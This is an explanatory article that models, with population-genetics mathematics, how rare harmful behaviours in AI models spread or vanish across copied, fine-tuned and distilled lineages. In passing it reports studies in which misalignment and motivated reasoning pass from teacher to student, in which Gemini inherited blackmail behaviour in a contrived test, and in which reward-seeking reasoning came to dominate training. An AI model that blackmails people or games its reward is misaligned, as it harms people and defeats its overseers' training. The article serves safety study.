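# How a rare harmful behaviour spreads or dies out in lineages of copied, fine-tuned and distilled AI models

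## Lineages of models and what fixation means in them

Developers build many AI models from earlier ones. They copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), train those weights further, or train another model on its answers. The resulting chain or tree of models is called a lineage. A model often shares behaviours with the one it was built from, including some that nobody wanted.

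Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000, and its developer trains the next model, the student, to imitate 10,000 of its answers. On average, one of those answers contains the dangerous advice, but the chance that none does is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. A student that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would then never give the advice. The chance that three or more answers contain it is 8%, and such a student would then start with at least three times the first model's rate. Over many generations of models, luck alone can make the habit vanish, linger at a low rate or, occasionally, take over. The odds change if a filter or a reward responds to the advice, or if a student picks up more or less than its data visibly contain.

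Since the 1930s, population geneticists have studied how likely a rare gene variant is to spread through a whole population. Their results are exact under stated assumptions. Whether the results apply to AI models depends on how one model descends from another and on what counts as the population.

### How one model descends from another

The simplest form of descent is an exact copy of the weight file. A model's output frequency for a behaviour, meaning the share of its outputs that show it, depends on its weights, its prompts and its sampling settings. A copy has the same weights, so under the same conditions it has the same output frequency, however many copies are made. The observed counts will still differ by chance, so over 10,000 answers each, one copy may give the dangerous advice twice and another not at all. These differences don't change the weights, and later models can inherit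 them only if somebody trains on the outputs. Copying does increase the number of models with the behaviour, and with it the total number of dangerous answers.

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and trains them further on new data. The child keeps whatever the new training does not change. The biologist Gilestro (2026) points out in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that this is the inheritance of acquired characters, which Lamarck proposed and biology rejected, because the child starts with what the parent learned in its lifetime. Gilestro followed three lineages of a small language model for six generations. Each generation learned a new skill from 300 examples, with 150 examples of older skills mixed in. In the lineages that were allowed to stay unmerged, accuracy on the first skill rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88. These skills were harmless, such as answering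 science questions, and the older examples were included to preserve them, whereas a harmful behaviour would be reinforced this way only by accident.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student's developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights, so a lineage can cross from one company to another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes defences against outsiders who distil its models. It is harder to say what a student inherits than what a copy of the weights inherits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. That preference is harmless, but the paper also found that misalignment can pass through data in the same way. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer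 through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) studied an undesirable trait. The teacher had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices when a rule forbade them. Students from three model families picked up the motivated reasoning, and this could happen even when no answer to the training dilemmas broke a rule.

Other traits do not pass from teacher to student. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, a study by the company CTGT, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used a Chinese teacher model that scored 45 points more censored on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls. Students that learned finance from its answers showed no more censorship than the American model they started from. This result may differ from the owl case because the teacher and students had different starting weights, and hidden transfer of that kind seems to need the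 same initialisation. The subject may also matter, since finance answers give a student few examples of political censorship.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind examined what they call hereditary traits in Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. For some small sets of training prompts, replacing the answers with those from a different teacher model removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. A developer who deletes suspicious training examples may therefore leave the inherited traits in place.

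A model can also have one parent for its weights and another for its data. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024), every child started from the same original image-generation model and learned from pictures that the previous child had made. Image quality began to deteriorate by the third round, even though the weights were reset each time. A family tree that recorded only weights would show these models as siblings, but would not show that each had learned from the one before. The trait in these experiments was visual quality, not harm.

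Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. If only one of N parent models has a particular weight change, averaging reduces that change to 1/N of its size. The behaviour that depends on the change does not necessarily shrink in the same proportion, because a network's outputs are not proportional to its weights.

### Drift, selection, fixation and loss

Drift is random change in a frequency, caused by finite sampling, with no tendency up or down. The 37% chance above is an example. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) works out the simplest textual case, a model that learns only how often each word occurs and then writes the entire training text for its successor. If a word makes up a share μ of the text in one generation, its expected share in the next is also μ, with variance μ(1 − μ)/M, where M is the number of words in the new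 text. This is the Wright-Fisher process, the standard genetic model of drift, in which each generation is a random sample of fixed size from the last.

Rare words disappear even though the average frequency of a word doesn't change. Once a word has dropped out of the text, the next model has no copy of it to learn from. Geneticists call this loss. The opposite is fixation, where every member of the population has the variant and there is nothing else left to sample. Drift ends in either state, unless something brings the missing variant back from outside.

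Selection is systematic change that occurs because models with a behaviour leave more or fewer descendants than models without it. Fitness is the expected number of descendants or copies, relative to the alternatives. A variant is neutral when it does not affect fitness. Even a dangerous behaviour is neutral if no filter, reward or choice of parent model responds to it or to something correlated with it.

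The Price equation, a standard identity in evolutionary theory that *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies to AI systems that design their successors, separates selection from changes in transmission:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Let z be 1 for a model with the behaviour and 0 for one without it, and let w be the number of children a model has. Bars mark averages, and Δz is the average difference between a model's children and the model itself. If one of ten models is a carrier and has three children, while the other nine have one each, the first term is 0.15. This raises the share of carriers from 10% of the parents to 25% of the children, or three out of twelve. If further training removes the behaviour from one of those three, the second term is about −0.08, and two of the twelve children are carriers.

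*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes the equation as "an accounting correspondence", not a law that predicts how w will behave. The first term is the same whether the carrier in the example had three children because developers preferred it, which is selection, or because three developers happened to pick it, which is drift.

### What counts as the population

Researchers have applied this vocabulary to quite different things, and a result about one of them does not transfer automatically to another.

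| Population | What passes on | One generation | Fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in a training set | A way of answering, through outputs that enter the next model's data | Sampling from a parent and training a child | Every output of the model shows the behaviour |
| Competing responses in reinforcement learning | A way of responding, as training raises its probability | One update of the model's weights | The model responds that way every time the situation arises |
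| Models in an ecosystem | A whole model, through its weights or its outputs | The making of a child from a parent | Every model in the population has the behaviour |

The training-set version is the easiest to misread. Gilestro's basic model has one parent and one child per generation, and the "population" is the sample of examples on which the child trains. The population size in the drift formulas is therefore the number of training examples. Using the number of models instead, say ten models rather than a million examples, would greatly overstate the strength of drift.

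In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more probable. Probability moves between ways of responding inside a single model, with no births or deaths. Some simple learning rules of this type follow the replicator equation, a basic description of selection in which the share x of a response type changes at the rate x(f − f̄). Here f is the type's payoff, with reward taking the place of fitness, and f̄ is the average payoff. The correspondence is looser for a large network, where one update can shift thousands of responses at once.

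Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. *Physics of RL* describes a mathematical toy model in which reasoning aimed at the reward itself can start out rare and still dominate after training, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. Such reward-seeking is more a safety concern than a harmful act, and a toy model cannot establish how often real training produces it.

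In an ecosystem, the members are whole models, and developers select among them. According to Gilestro, the public repository Hugging Face alone passed three million models in 2026, most of them descended from a few foundation models. Generations are not synchronised, so a base model and its great-grandchild can each gain a new direct descendant on the same day.

### Output frequency and carrier frequency

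Fixation concerns output frequency (how often the behaviour appears) when the population is training samples or competing responses, but carrier frequency (the share of models that have the behaviour at all) when it is an ecosystem of models. The two frequencies can differ greatly, because every model in an ecosystem can have a behaviour that each one almost never produces.

Two hypothetical ecosystems each contain 1,000 models. In the first, every model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000. In the second, one model gives it in every answer and the other 999 never do. The behaviour has reached fixation in the first ecosystem, where its carrier frequency is 100%, compared with 0.1% in the second. Yet if all the models answer the same number of questions, the second ecosystem produces ten times as many dangerous answers. In Gilestro's framework, if a fraction q of parents have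 a rare trait and each of those parents shows it with frequency p, the trait's expected frequency in a child's training sample is q·p. This is 1 in 10,000 for the first ecosystem and 1 in 1,000 for the second.

The problem in the second ecosystem is nonetheless much easier to deal with. Anyone who tests the bad model sees the advice in the first answer, and 999 clean models are available to replace it. In the first ecosystem, a tester who asks a model 1,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of seeing the advice even once, and there is no clean relative to replace the model with. Carrier frequency can also reach 100% very easily. If a base model has the habit and developers make 999 exact copies of it, carrier frequency is 100% from the start, even though the habit has not become more common in any single model.

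The definition of a carrier is partly a matter of convention. Riis's simplest models give zero probability to anything absent from their training text, so a behaviour missing from that text is lost completely. Neural networks often behave differently. Gilestro found that small sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen. In real models, a carrier therefore has to be defined as a model that produces the behaviour more often than a stated threshold on a stated set of prompts, and loss as a fall below that threshold. Two investigators using different thresholds could disagree about whether a behaviour had died out in the same family of models.

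### Where the analogy came from

Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher had developed the basic model of genetic drift by the early 1930s, and Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta worked out the expected times to fixation and loss in the 1960s. Studies of language later extended this work from genes to learning. In *Words as alleles*, Reali and Griffiths (2010) treated competing words as variants of a gene and connected drift to learners who infer word frequencies from what they hear. Blythe (2011) argued that neutral evolution should be the null model for language change, which researchers should rule out before claiming that speakers prefer a form.

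*Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016) examined 36 English verbs with competing past tenses and could reject drift at the 5% level for only six. In four of those six, selection favoured the irregular form, such as "dove" over "dived", contrary to the standard expectation that verbs become more regular.

In *Structural Drift*, Crutchfield and Whalen (2012) studied a closer analogue of model-making, chains in which each learner infers a model from its teacher's output and then generates the data for its own student. They found that the genetic definition of fixation was too narrow once learners could pick up patterns. For example, learners pass on a strict alternation between A and B unchanged forever, even though neither letter takes over. A behaviour tied to one kind of prompt might similarly remain stable down a lineage while appearing in few outputs.

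Yoon and colleagues, Riis and Gilestro have since applied the genetic models directly to AI systems that train on AI output. Their experiments track picture quality, words, handwritten digits and task skills. The distillation studies of harmful traits belong to a separate line of research that mostly doesn't use the genetic models.

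## The chance of fixation under drift and selection

The Moran process is the simplest population model in which drift and selection act together, and it has an exact formula for the chance of fixation. The statistician Patrick Moran introduced it in 1958 as a variation on Wright's model of drift. In Moran's version, births and deaths happen one at a time, instead of a whole generation being replaced at once.

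A company might keep 100 models in service, one of which is a carrier, meaning that it gives dangerous advice. At each step the company copies one model and retires one, so the total stays at 100. It picks the model to retire at random, but it is r times as likely to copy any given carrier as any given non-carrier. If r is 1, the dangerous advice doesn't affect which model the company copies. If r is 1.1, carriers have a 10% advantage, perhaps because users like their confident tone.

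Geneticists call a mutation harmful when this relative fitness r is below 1. This meaning is unrelated to harm to users, so a behaviour that endangers people can be advantageous in the genetic sense, with r above 1.

### From single steps to the chance of fixation

Let i be the number of carriers and N the size of the population. The number of carriers rises when the company copies a carrier and retires a non-carrier, and it falls in the opposite case:

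P(up) = [ri/(ri + N − i)] × [(N − i)/N]

P(down) = [(N − i)/(ri + N − i)] × [i/N]

At all other steps the company copies and retires the same type, so the number of carriers stays the same. The first probability divided by the second is r. As Galanis, Göbel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Amplifiers for the Moran Process*, the number of carriers is therefore r times as likely to rise as to fall, however many there are. If we ignore the steps that change nothing, the number of carriers follows a random walk that goes up with probability r/(r + 1) and down with probability 1/(r + 1). The walk stops at 0 (loss) or N (fixation).

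Let u(i) be the chance of fixation starting from i carriers. It must equal the average of the chances after the next change:

u(i) = [r/(r + 1)] u(i + 1) + [1/(r + 1)] u(i − 1)

Rearranging this gives

u(i + 1) − u(i) = [u(i) − u(i − 1)]/r

Each extra carrier therefore adds 1/r times as much to the chance of fixation as the previous one did. The first adds u(1), the second u(1)/r, the third u(1)/r², and so on. All N contributions must add up to 1, because fixation has already happened when every model is a carrier. Summing the series gives the formula:

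u(i) = (1 − r^−i)/(1 − r^−N)

When r = 1, every carrier adds the same amount to the chance of fixation, so the chance is i/N. This also follows from ancestry. If no model has an advantage, each of the N models is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population, and i of them are carriers.

The table shows the chance that a single carrier among 100 models takes over.

| Relative fitness r | Chance of fixation | Multiple of the neutral chance |
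|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 0.0058 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.0157 | 1.57 |
| 1.1 | 0.091 | 9.1 |

Most advantageous variants still die out. With a 10% advantage, a behaviour that starts in a single carrier is nine times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one, but it still disappears in 91% of cases. Nearly all of the risk of dying out comes while carriers are rare. A single carrier has a 48% chance of vanishing the first time the number of carriers changes. Starting from ten carriers, the chance of fixation is 61%, and from fifty it is 99%. A larger population would barely change the chance of fixation from a single carrier, which tends to 1 − 1/r as N grows, or 9.1% for r = 1.1.

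Disadvantageous variants have a real chance of fixation only in small populations. At r = 0.9, a single carrier takes over a population of 100 about three times in a million. In a population of ten, it takes over about 6% of the time, not far below the 10% for a neutral variant.

McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013), in *Formal properties of the probability of fixation*, use an identity that shows that selection has more effect in larger populations. In a population of N, a single carrier with fitness r is r^(N − 1) times as likely to fix as one with fitness 1/r. For r = 1.1, this ratio is about 2.4 in a population of ten and about 12,500 in a population of 100.

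### Replacing a whole generation at once

The Wright-Fisher process would apply instead if the company retired all 100 models together and built 100 successors. It also better fits a series of training sets, where N is the number of answers and a carrier is an answer that shows the behaviour.

Let the selection coefficient be s = r − 1 and the share of carriers be x. Each new member independently has a carrier as its parent with probability x(1 + s)/(1 + sx). With no selection (s = 0), this probability is x, and the process reduces to the drift described earlier for words in a text.

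The Wright-Fisher process has no equally simple exact formula. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, found an approximation that works well when the population is large and s is small. Kimura treated the frequency as if it moved continuously, so that only the mean and the variance of its change per generation matter. For a population whose members each carry one copy of the variant or none, these are

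M = sx(1 − x) and V = x(1 − x)/N

The first describes selection and the second drift. As in the Moran process, the chance of fixation now must equal the average chance one generation later. For small changes this condition becomes

M u′(x) + (V/2) u″(x) = 0

where u′ is the slope of the chance of fixation as the starting frequency rises, and u″ is the rate at which that slope changes. The factor x(1 − x) appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves u″ = −2Ns u′. The slope is therefore proportional to e^(−2Nsx). Adding up the slope from 0 to the starting frequency p, and scaling the result so that the chance is 1 when everyone is a carrier, gives

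u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp))/(1 − e^(−2Ns))

A single carrier has p = 1/N. With N = 100, its chance of fixation is about 0.023 at s = 0.01 and 0.18 at s = 0.1, both higher than in the Moran process. At s = −0.01 the chance is 0.0032, lower than the 0.0058 in the Moran process. Selection is therefore more effective here than in the Moran process, whether it favours the carrier or acts against it.

### Where the factors of two come from

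Published versions of these formulas differ by factors of two, and mixing them up can double or halve an estimate. One reason they differ is that some are written for diploid organisms, which have two copies of most genes, and others for haploid organisms, which have one. Humans and most other animals are diploid, while bacteria are haploid.

Most of Kimura's examples concern diploids. A population of N diploids contains 2N copies of a gene, so drift is half as strong, V becomes x(1 − x)/(2N), and the exponent 2Ns becomes 4Ns. Kimura noted that the general method applies equally to haploid and asexual organisms. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, a simulation study of how biochemical pathways evolve, covers both cases by writing the exponent as 2cNs, where c is 1 for haploids and 2 for diploids.

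The haploid version suits AI models because a model has a single set of weights, with no second version of each behaviour inherited from another parent that could mask the first. Even a merged model, which has several parents, ends up with one set of weights. An answer in a training set likewise counts once.

The other factor of two separates the Wright-Fisher process from the Moran process. In *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024) explain that selection has the same effect in both over one generation, but drift is twice as strong in the Moran process, where a generation means N births. The extra drift comes from differences in lifespan. Some models happen to stay in use longer and get more chances to leave copies, while others may be retired before leaving any. This raises the variance in the number of copies per model from about 1 in the Wright-Fisher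 process to about 2 in the Moran process.

| Process | Exponent in the denominator | One neutral copy | One copy with a small advantage, large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran, haploid | Ns | 1/N | s |
| Wright-Fisher, haploid | 2Ns | 1/N | 2s |
| Wright-Fisher, diploid | 4Ns | 1/(2N) | 2s |

The exact Moran formula fits this pattern because r^−N equals e^(−N ln r), and ln r is close to s when the advantage is small. McCandlish and colleagues define s as ln r, which makes the exponential form exact.

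Developers usually replace more than one of their models at a time, but not all of them. Alexandre and colleagues also solved this case, assuming that a fixed fraction ρ of the population is replaced at each step. The exponent is 2Ns/(2 − ρ). If a company replaced half of its models at each step, the exponent would be about 1.33Ns, closer to the Moran value than to the Wright-Fisher value.

### Haldane's approximation

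J. B. S. Haldane had already found a simpler rule in 1927. In a large Wright-Fisher population, a single carrier with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of taking over. An advantage of 1% therefore gives it a chance of about 2%.

ICTS's *Population Genetics Course*, a set of teaching notes from an Indian research institute, derives the rule in a few lines. While carriers are rare they hardly compete with each other, so each one's descendants form a separate family tree. Suppose the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of many independent and individually unlikely events, with mean 1 + s. Let Q be the chance that the carrier's line survives indefinitely. The line dies out only if the lines of all its children die out, which gives

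1 − Q = e^(−Q(1 + s))

When Q and s are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − Q(1 + s) + Q²/2, and solving for Q gives Q ≈ 2s. The 2s rule becomes less accurate as s grows. At s = 0.1 it gives 20%, compared with 17.6% from the full equation and 18.1% from Kimura's formula.

The same equation gives the chance that the carrier's line has ended by each generation. With a 10% advantage, the line has a 33% chance of ending in the first generation and a 75% chance of ending within ten. The figures for a neutral carrier are 37% and 84%. The advantage makes little difference at first because a carrier that has it can still leave no children by chance.

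*Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) derives a limit on how long this dangerous period lasts. For the 10% advantage, the chance of having survived so far falls to within a tenth of its final value after at most 23 generations. For a 1% advantage, the limit is 239 generations. A weakly favoured behaviour can therefore remain at risk of being lost by chance for longer than most model families are likely to last.

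The chance of fixation also depends on how unequally members reproduce. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, generalised Haldane's rule by proving that, for a broad class of populations, the chance is 2s divided by the variance in the number of children. In the Moran process this variance is 2, so the chance is s.

The variance could be much larger. If one model in ten has ten children and the others have none, the variance is 9, and a single carrier with a 10% advantage has only about a 2% chance of fixation. The proof by Boenkost and colleagues requires that no single member's descendants swamp everyone else's. It also confirms that an advantageous variant is most at risk of being lost early on. Once it has grown well beyond a handful of copies, it is very likely to reach a substantial share of the population, and from there it is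 almost certain to fix.

### When luck outweighs selection

Selection has almost no influence on the outcome when the absolute value of Ns is well below 1. Kimura's formula then gives a single carrier a fixation chance of about (1 + Ns)/N, which differs by only a small percentage from the neutral chance of 1/N. Geneticists call variants under such weak selection nearly neutral.

The effect of a 0.1% disadvantage depends heavily on population size. Among 100 models, Ns is −0.1, and a single carrier's chance of fixation is 0.90%, compared with 1% under neutrality. Among 10,000 models, Ns is −10, and the chance is about four in a trillion, compared with one in 10,000 under neutrality. A filter that made developers slightly less likely to copy models with the harmful behaviour would therefore almost guarantee that the behaviour did not fix in the larger population, but would do little to prevent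 fixation in the smaller one.

The nearly neutral zone has no sharp boundary. McCandlish and colleagues mention two published cut-offs, one corresponding to an absolute value of Ns far below 1 in the Wright-Fisher process and the other to a value below 2. They call any specific cut-off arbitrary, because the influence of luck fades smoothly as the absolute value of Ns grows.

They also show that the chance of fixation splits into two parts. One part would remain in an infinite population. The other is due to luck in a finite population, and is nearly the same size whether a small effect on fitness is good or bad. In the table for 100 models, the carrier with r = 1.01 has a 1.57% chance of fixation, made up of 0.99 percentage points from the first part and 0.58 from the second. The carrier with r = 0.99 has only the second part, which is also 0.58%.

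The N that determines the strength of drift is often much smaller than the number of members. This effective population size (Nₑ) is the size of an idealised Wright-Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one. A Moran population of 100 has an effective size of 50 because it drifts twice as fast as a Wright-Fisher population of 100. Alexandre and colleagues found that three common definitions of effective size, based on variance, loss of diversity and shared ancestry, give the same value in their model, though the definitions can give different values in other populations.

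Unequal reproduction and temporary bottlenecks both lower the effective population size. In a neutral Wright-Fisher population of size N, each generation removes on average a fraction 1/N of the diversity, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen members differ. One very small generation can therefore remove more diversity than many large ones combined. A population with 1,000 members for nine generations and ten members for one has an average size of 901, but over those ten generations it drifts like a constant population of about 92.

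In Kimura's formula, the effective size Nₑ replaces N in the exponents, while a single carrier still starts at a frequency of 1/N. A neutral carrier's chance of fixation therefore remains 1/N, however unequal reproduction is, but the chance for other variants can change greatly. Among 100 models, a carrier with a 1% disadvantage has a 0.32% chance of fixation if the effective size is also 100. If a few parents supply so many of the children that the effective size is ten, the chance rises to 0.90%, close to the neutral value of 1%. Anyone relying on selection to remove a dangerous behaviour needs to know the effective size, which may be much smaller than the number of models or training examples.

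### How long fixation and loss take

*The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant* (Kimura, 1970) gives an average of 4Nₑ generations for a neutral variant to go from one copy to fixation in a diploid population. In a haploid Wright-Fisher population the average is about 2N, or 200 generations if N is 100. The standard deviation in this example is about 108 generations, with a long tail of slower cases. These averages exclude variants that die out, as 99% of neutral single copies do when N is 100.

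Tracing ancestry backwards explains the figure. Two members of the current generation have a 1/N chance of sharing a parent, so on average their most recent common ancestor lived N generations ago. For the whole population, the number of separate ancestral lines falls quickly at first and then slowly, and the last two take half of the total time to merge. A neutral variant that fixes must spread from one ancestor to everybody, which takes about as long. In the Moran process, fixation takes only about N generations because drift is stronger. For N = 100, that is roughly 10,000 individual replacements.

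Loss is much faster than fixation. Crutchfield and Whalen, in work on chains of learners, use Kimura and Ohta's formulas for both outcomes. In the haploid version, a single neutral copy that disappears takes about 2 ln N generations on average to do so, which is roughly nine generations when N is 100 and 28 when N is a million.

The difference matters most for training sets, where N is large. If every student learned from 10,000 answers by its predecessor, a neutral habit that began in one answer would take about 20,000 generations of students, on average, to spread to all the answers by drift. The lineages in Gilestro's experiments ran for six generations. Drift can easily remove a rare habit from such a lineage, but is very unlikely to make it universal in any realistic number of generations. In an ecosystem of ten models, however, neutral fixation takes only about 20 generations.

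Selection speeds up a takeover. Once an advantageous variant has enough copies to be safe from accidental loss, its ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation, so the time to take over depends on the logarithm of the population size. With a 10% advantage, steady growth from one carrier to all but one takes about 96 generations in a population of 100 and about 290 in a population of a million. A neutral variant would need about two million generations in the larger population.

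McCandlish and colleagues cite a classical result that, for variants that fix, the expected time to fixation depends on the size of Ns but not on its sign. A variant with a 1% disadvantage is much less likely to take over than one with a 1% advantage, but when it does, it takes about as long on average. A rapid takeover therefore doesn't prove that a behaviour was advantageous.

### What the formulas assume

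All of these results rest on the same simplified picture of reproduction. It has five main assumptions:

- The size of the population is constant. Every birth in the Moran process comes with a death, and every Wright-Fisher generation has N members. In a growing population, members have more than one child on average, so fewer variants disappear while they are rare.
- The population mixes at random, so that any member can be the parent of any new one. Galanis and colleagues study networks in which members can replace only their neighbours, and in some of these an advantageous variant is far more likely to fix.
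- Copying is faithful. A carrier's children are all carriers, with the same fitness as their parent. *From Bad to Good*, a simulation study of harmful mutations that spread, points out that Kimura's formula allows no further changes in the mutant's line before fixation or loss.
- Fitness is constant. It doesn't change over time or as carriers become more common. Kimura's 1962 paper explored one exception, in which the advantage fluctuates at random between generations. If the average advantage is a tenth of its variance and the variant starts at 1%, its chance of fixation is only about 3%, even in a very large population.
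- Nothing re-enters. A variant that disappears does not arise again, and once every member is a carrier, no non-carrier appears. The simulations in *From Bad to Good* had such high mutation rates that complete fixation was an impractical standard, and the study counted a mutation as fixed once 95% of genotypes had it.

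## Drift when a student is trained on a sample of its teacher's outputs

The simplest way to make a student is to have a teacher write M answers and train a new model on them. Suppose the student gives each kind of answer exactly as often as it appears in the training set. Suppose also that M of the student's answers become the whole training set for the next student. The lineage then follows the Wright-Fisher process, with the M answers as the population. Real students don't copy frequencies exactly, and developers usually mix in other data, so this idealised case is a baseline for judging real lineages.

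### Why sampling produces Wright-Fisher drift

The results Riis proved for words in a text also hold for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. If a fraction p of the teacher's answers contain dangerous advice and the student is trained on a sample of M answers, the expected fraction of the student's answers that contain dangerous advice is also p, with variance p(1 − p)/M. The chance that the training set contains no dangerous advice is (1 − p)^M.

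The match with genetics is exact because drawing an answer from such a student amounts to picking one of its M training answers at random and copying its type. So each answer in the next training set has one randomly chosen parent among the previous M. If k of the M answers are dangerous, the neutral chance of fixation is again k/M.

Riis also considers a text in which each generation replaces only a random fraction α of the words. The variance is then about α(2 − α) times its value under full replacement, so drift is 44% as fast when a quarter of the text is replaced. The chance of fixation is still k/M. Riis gives the effective population size under full replacement as M/2, using the diploid convention, but it is M in the haploid convention used here.

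### A behaviour that starts at one in 10,000

If the teacher gives a dangerous answer with probability p = 1/10,000 and the first training set contains M = 30,000 of its answers, the set will contain three dangerous answers on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 5%.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derived bounds on the chance that a behaviour is lost in later generations. The chance that a rare behaviour has disappeared by generation k is very close to e^(−Mp·g_k), where g₁ = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − e^(−g_k). The table applies this to the example. Its last column follows from the average over all lineages staying at 1 in 10,000, which means that the lineages that keep the behaviour must show it more often as others lose it.

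| Generations | Chance that the behaviour is gone | Average rate where it remains, per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 94% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 170 |

The behaviour has about a one in two chance of being lost within seven generations. The chance that it eventually takes over is only 1 in 10,000, and takeover would need about 60,000 generations on average, which is more than 160 years for a company that trained a new student every day. The chance that the behaviour ever reaches 1% of outputs is about 1%, and the lineages in which it does would take about 300 generations on average to get there.

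Drift removes a rare behaviour from most lineages, but it doesn't reduce the expected amount of dangerous advice. Of 1,000 separate lineages, about 57 would still give the advice after 100 generations, and those 57 would give it on average 18 times as often as the original teacher.

Drift is just as likely to remove a rare behaviour that developers want, such as refusing an unusual kind of dangerous request. In a small experiment on Jane Austen's novels, Riis added rare misspellings to the text and repeatedly resampled it. The misspellings became less common, but so did rare words from the original text.

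Patterns made of several parts are lost more easily than their parts. Riis trained a model that predicts each word from the previous two on the works of Austen, Arthur Conan Doyle and Charles Darwin. In each generation, the model's output replaced the whole text. After 12 generations, 41% to 47% of the original words remained, but only 17% to 21% of the three-word sequences. A harmful behaviour that requires a particular series of steps might disappear in the same way while each step remains common. However, a modern language model can often recombine steps in ways that this simple model can't.

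The size of the training set strongly affects how long a rare behaviour lasts. Suresh and colleagues found that the time it takes for a word to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. If the dangerous advice started with 300 copies instead of three, the chance of losing it would reach one half after about 860 generations rather than seven.

Developers can also slow drift by making each training set larger than the last. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes repeated training as a random walk whose steps get shorter as the sample grows. In its simplest example, each model estimates an average from its predecessor's data. The error grows without limit if the sample size stays fixed, but if the sample doubles every generation, the total expected squared error never exceeds twice that of the first model. With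 doubling, each copy of the dangerous advice would leave two copies on average, and the chance that the advice ever disappeared would be only about 9%. Enlarging the training set to preserve rare skills would therefore also preserve rare harmful habits.

### Model collapse as drift

Much of this mathematics entered AI research through work on model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, and several groups soon worked out the theory for simple cases. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a model that learns how often each word follows a given context. They proved that a chain trained only on its own output always ends with a single word in that context, and that a word with initial probability p is the one that remains with probability p, which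 is the neutral chance of fixation. They also showed that the expected time to total collapse is between order n and order n², where n is the sample size. Their simulations suggested that it is close to n, which agrees with Kimura's result of about 2n generations for a neutral variant that fixes.

These theories left open whether drift also determines when states are lost in trained neural networks. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, using a small network that predicted sequences of 30 possible states. They trained it on real sequences, then repeatedly retrained it on 100,000 samples of its own predictions until one state disappeared. Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, the first state disappeared after 311 generations on average. The distribution of these times closely matched a formula based only on the sample size and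 the states' starting frequencies.

Their formula gives the chance that a state with frequency p has disappeared by generation t as e^(−2Mp/t). It is accurate over many generations but not over a few. In the example with three expected copies, it correctly gives 94% after 100 generations, but it gives only 0.2% after one generation, when the true figure is 5%. A developer planning two or three rounds of distillation should use the exact expression (1 − p)^M for each round.

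Evidence from larger models fits the sampling explanation less well. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested whether more synthetic data would protect rare cases in medical text and chest X-rays. In one condition, each generation of text models learned from 5,000 samples, while in the other the number rose to 25,000 by the fourth generation. The image experiment used a similar increase, from 500 to 2,500. The extra data gave minimal protection. If sampling had caused most of the damage, larger samples should have helped more, so something else about the training was probably responsible.

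### Real data as immigration

The early theories mostly assumed that each synthetic dataset replaces the one before. *Position* (2025), a paper on what model collapse means, points out that replacement cuts the share of real data to zero after the first round, whereas the share falls only gradually if data accumulate. Keeping that share above some minimum is enough to prevent collapse if certain other conditions hold, but it isn't necessary.

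Gilestro treats real data as immigration, the arrival of individuals from a population that doesn't itself change. In Gilestro's basic model, a child learns from n samples of its parent's output and m samples of real data. Without real data, diversity shrinks by a fraction 1/n per generation. With real data it settles at

H = H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²)

where H* is the diversity of the real data. Gilestro's simulations matched both results to within 0.5%.

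When m is much smaller than n, the formula is close to H* × 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%, whether the parent supplies 200 samples or two million. This is because drift removes about 1/n of the diversity each generation, while real data replace about m/n of the sample. Increasing n weakens both effects equally, so the ratio of replacement to drift stays at about m.

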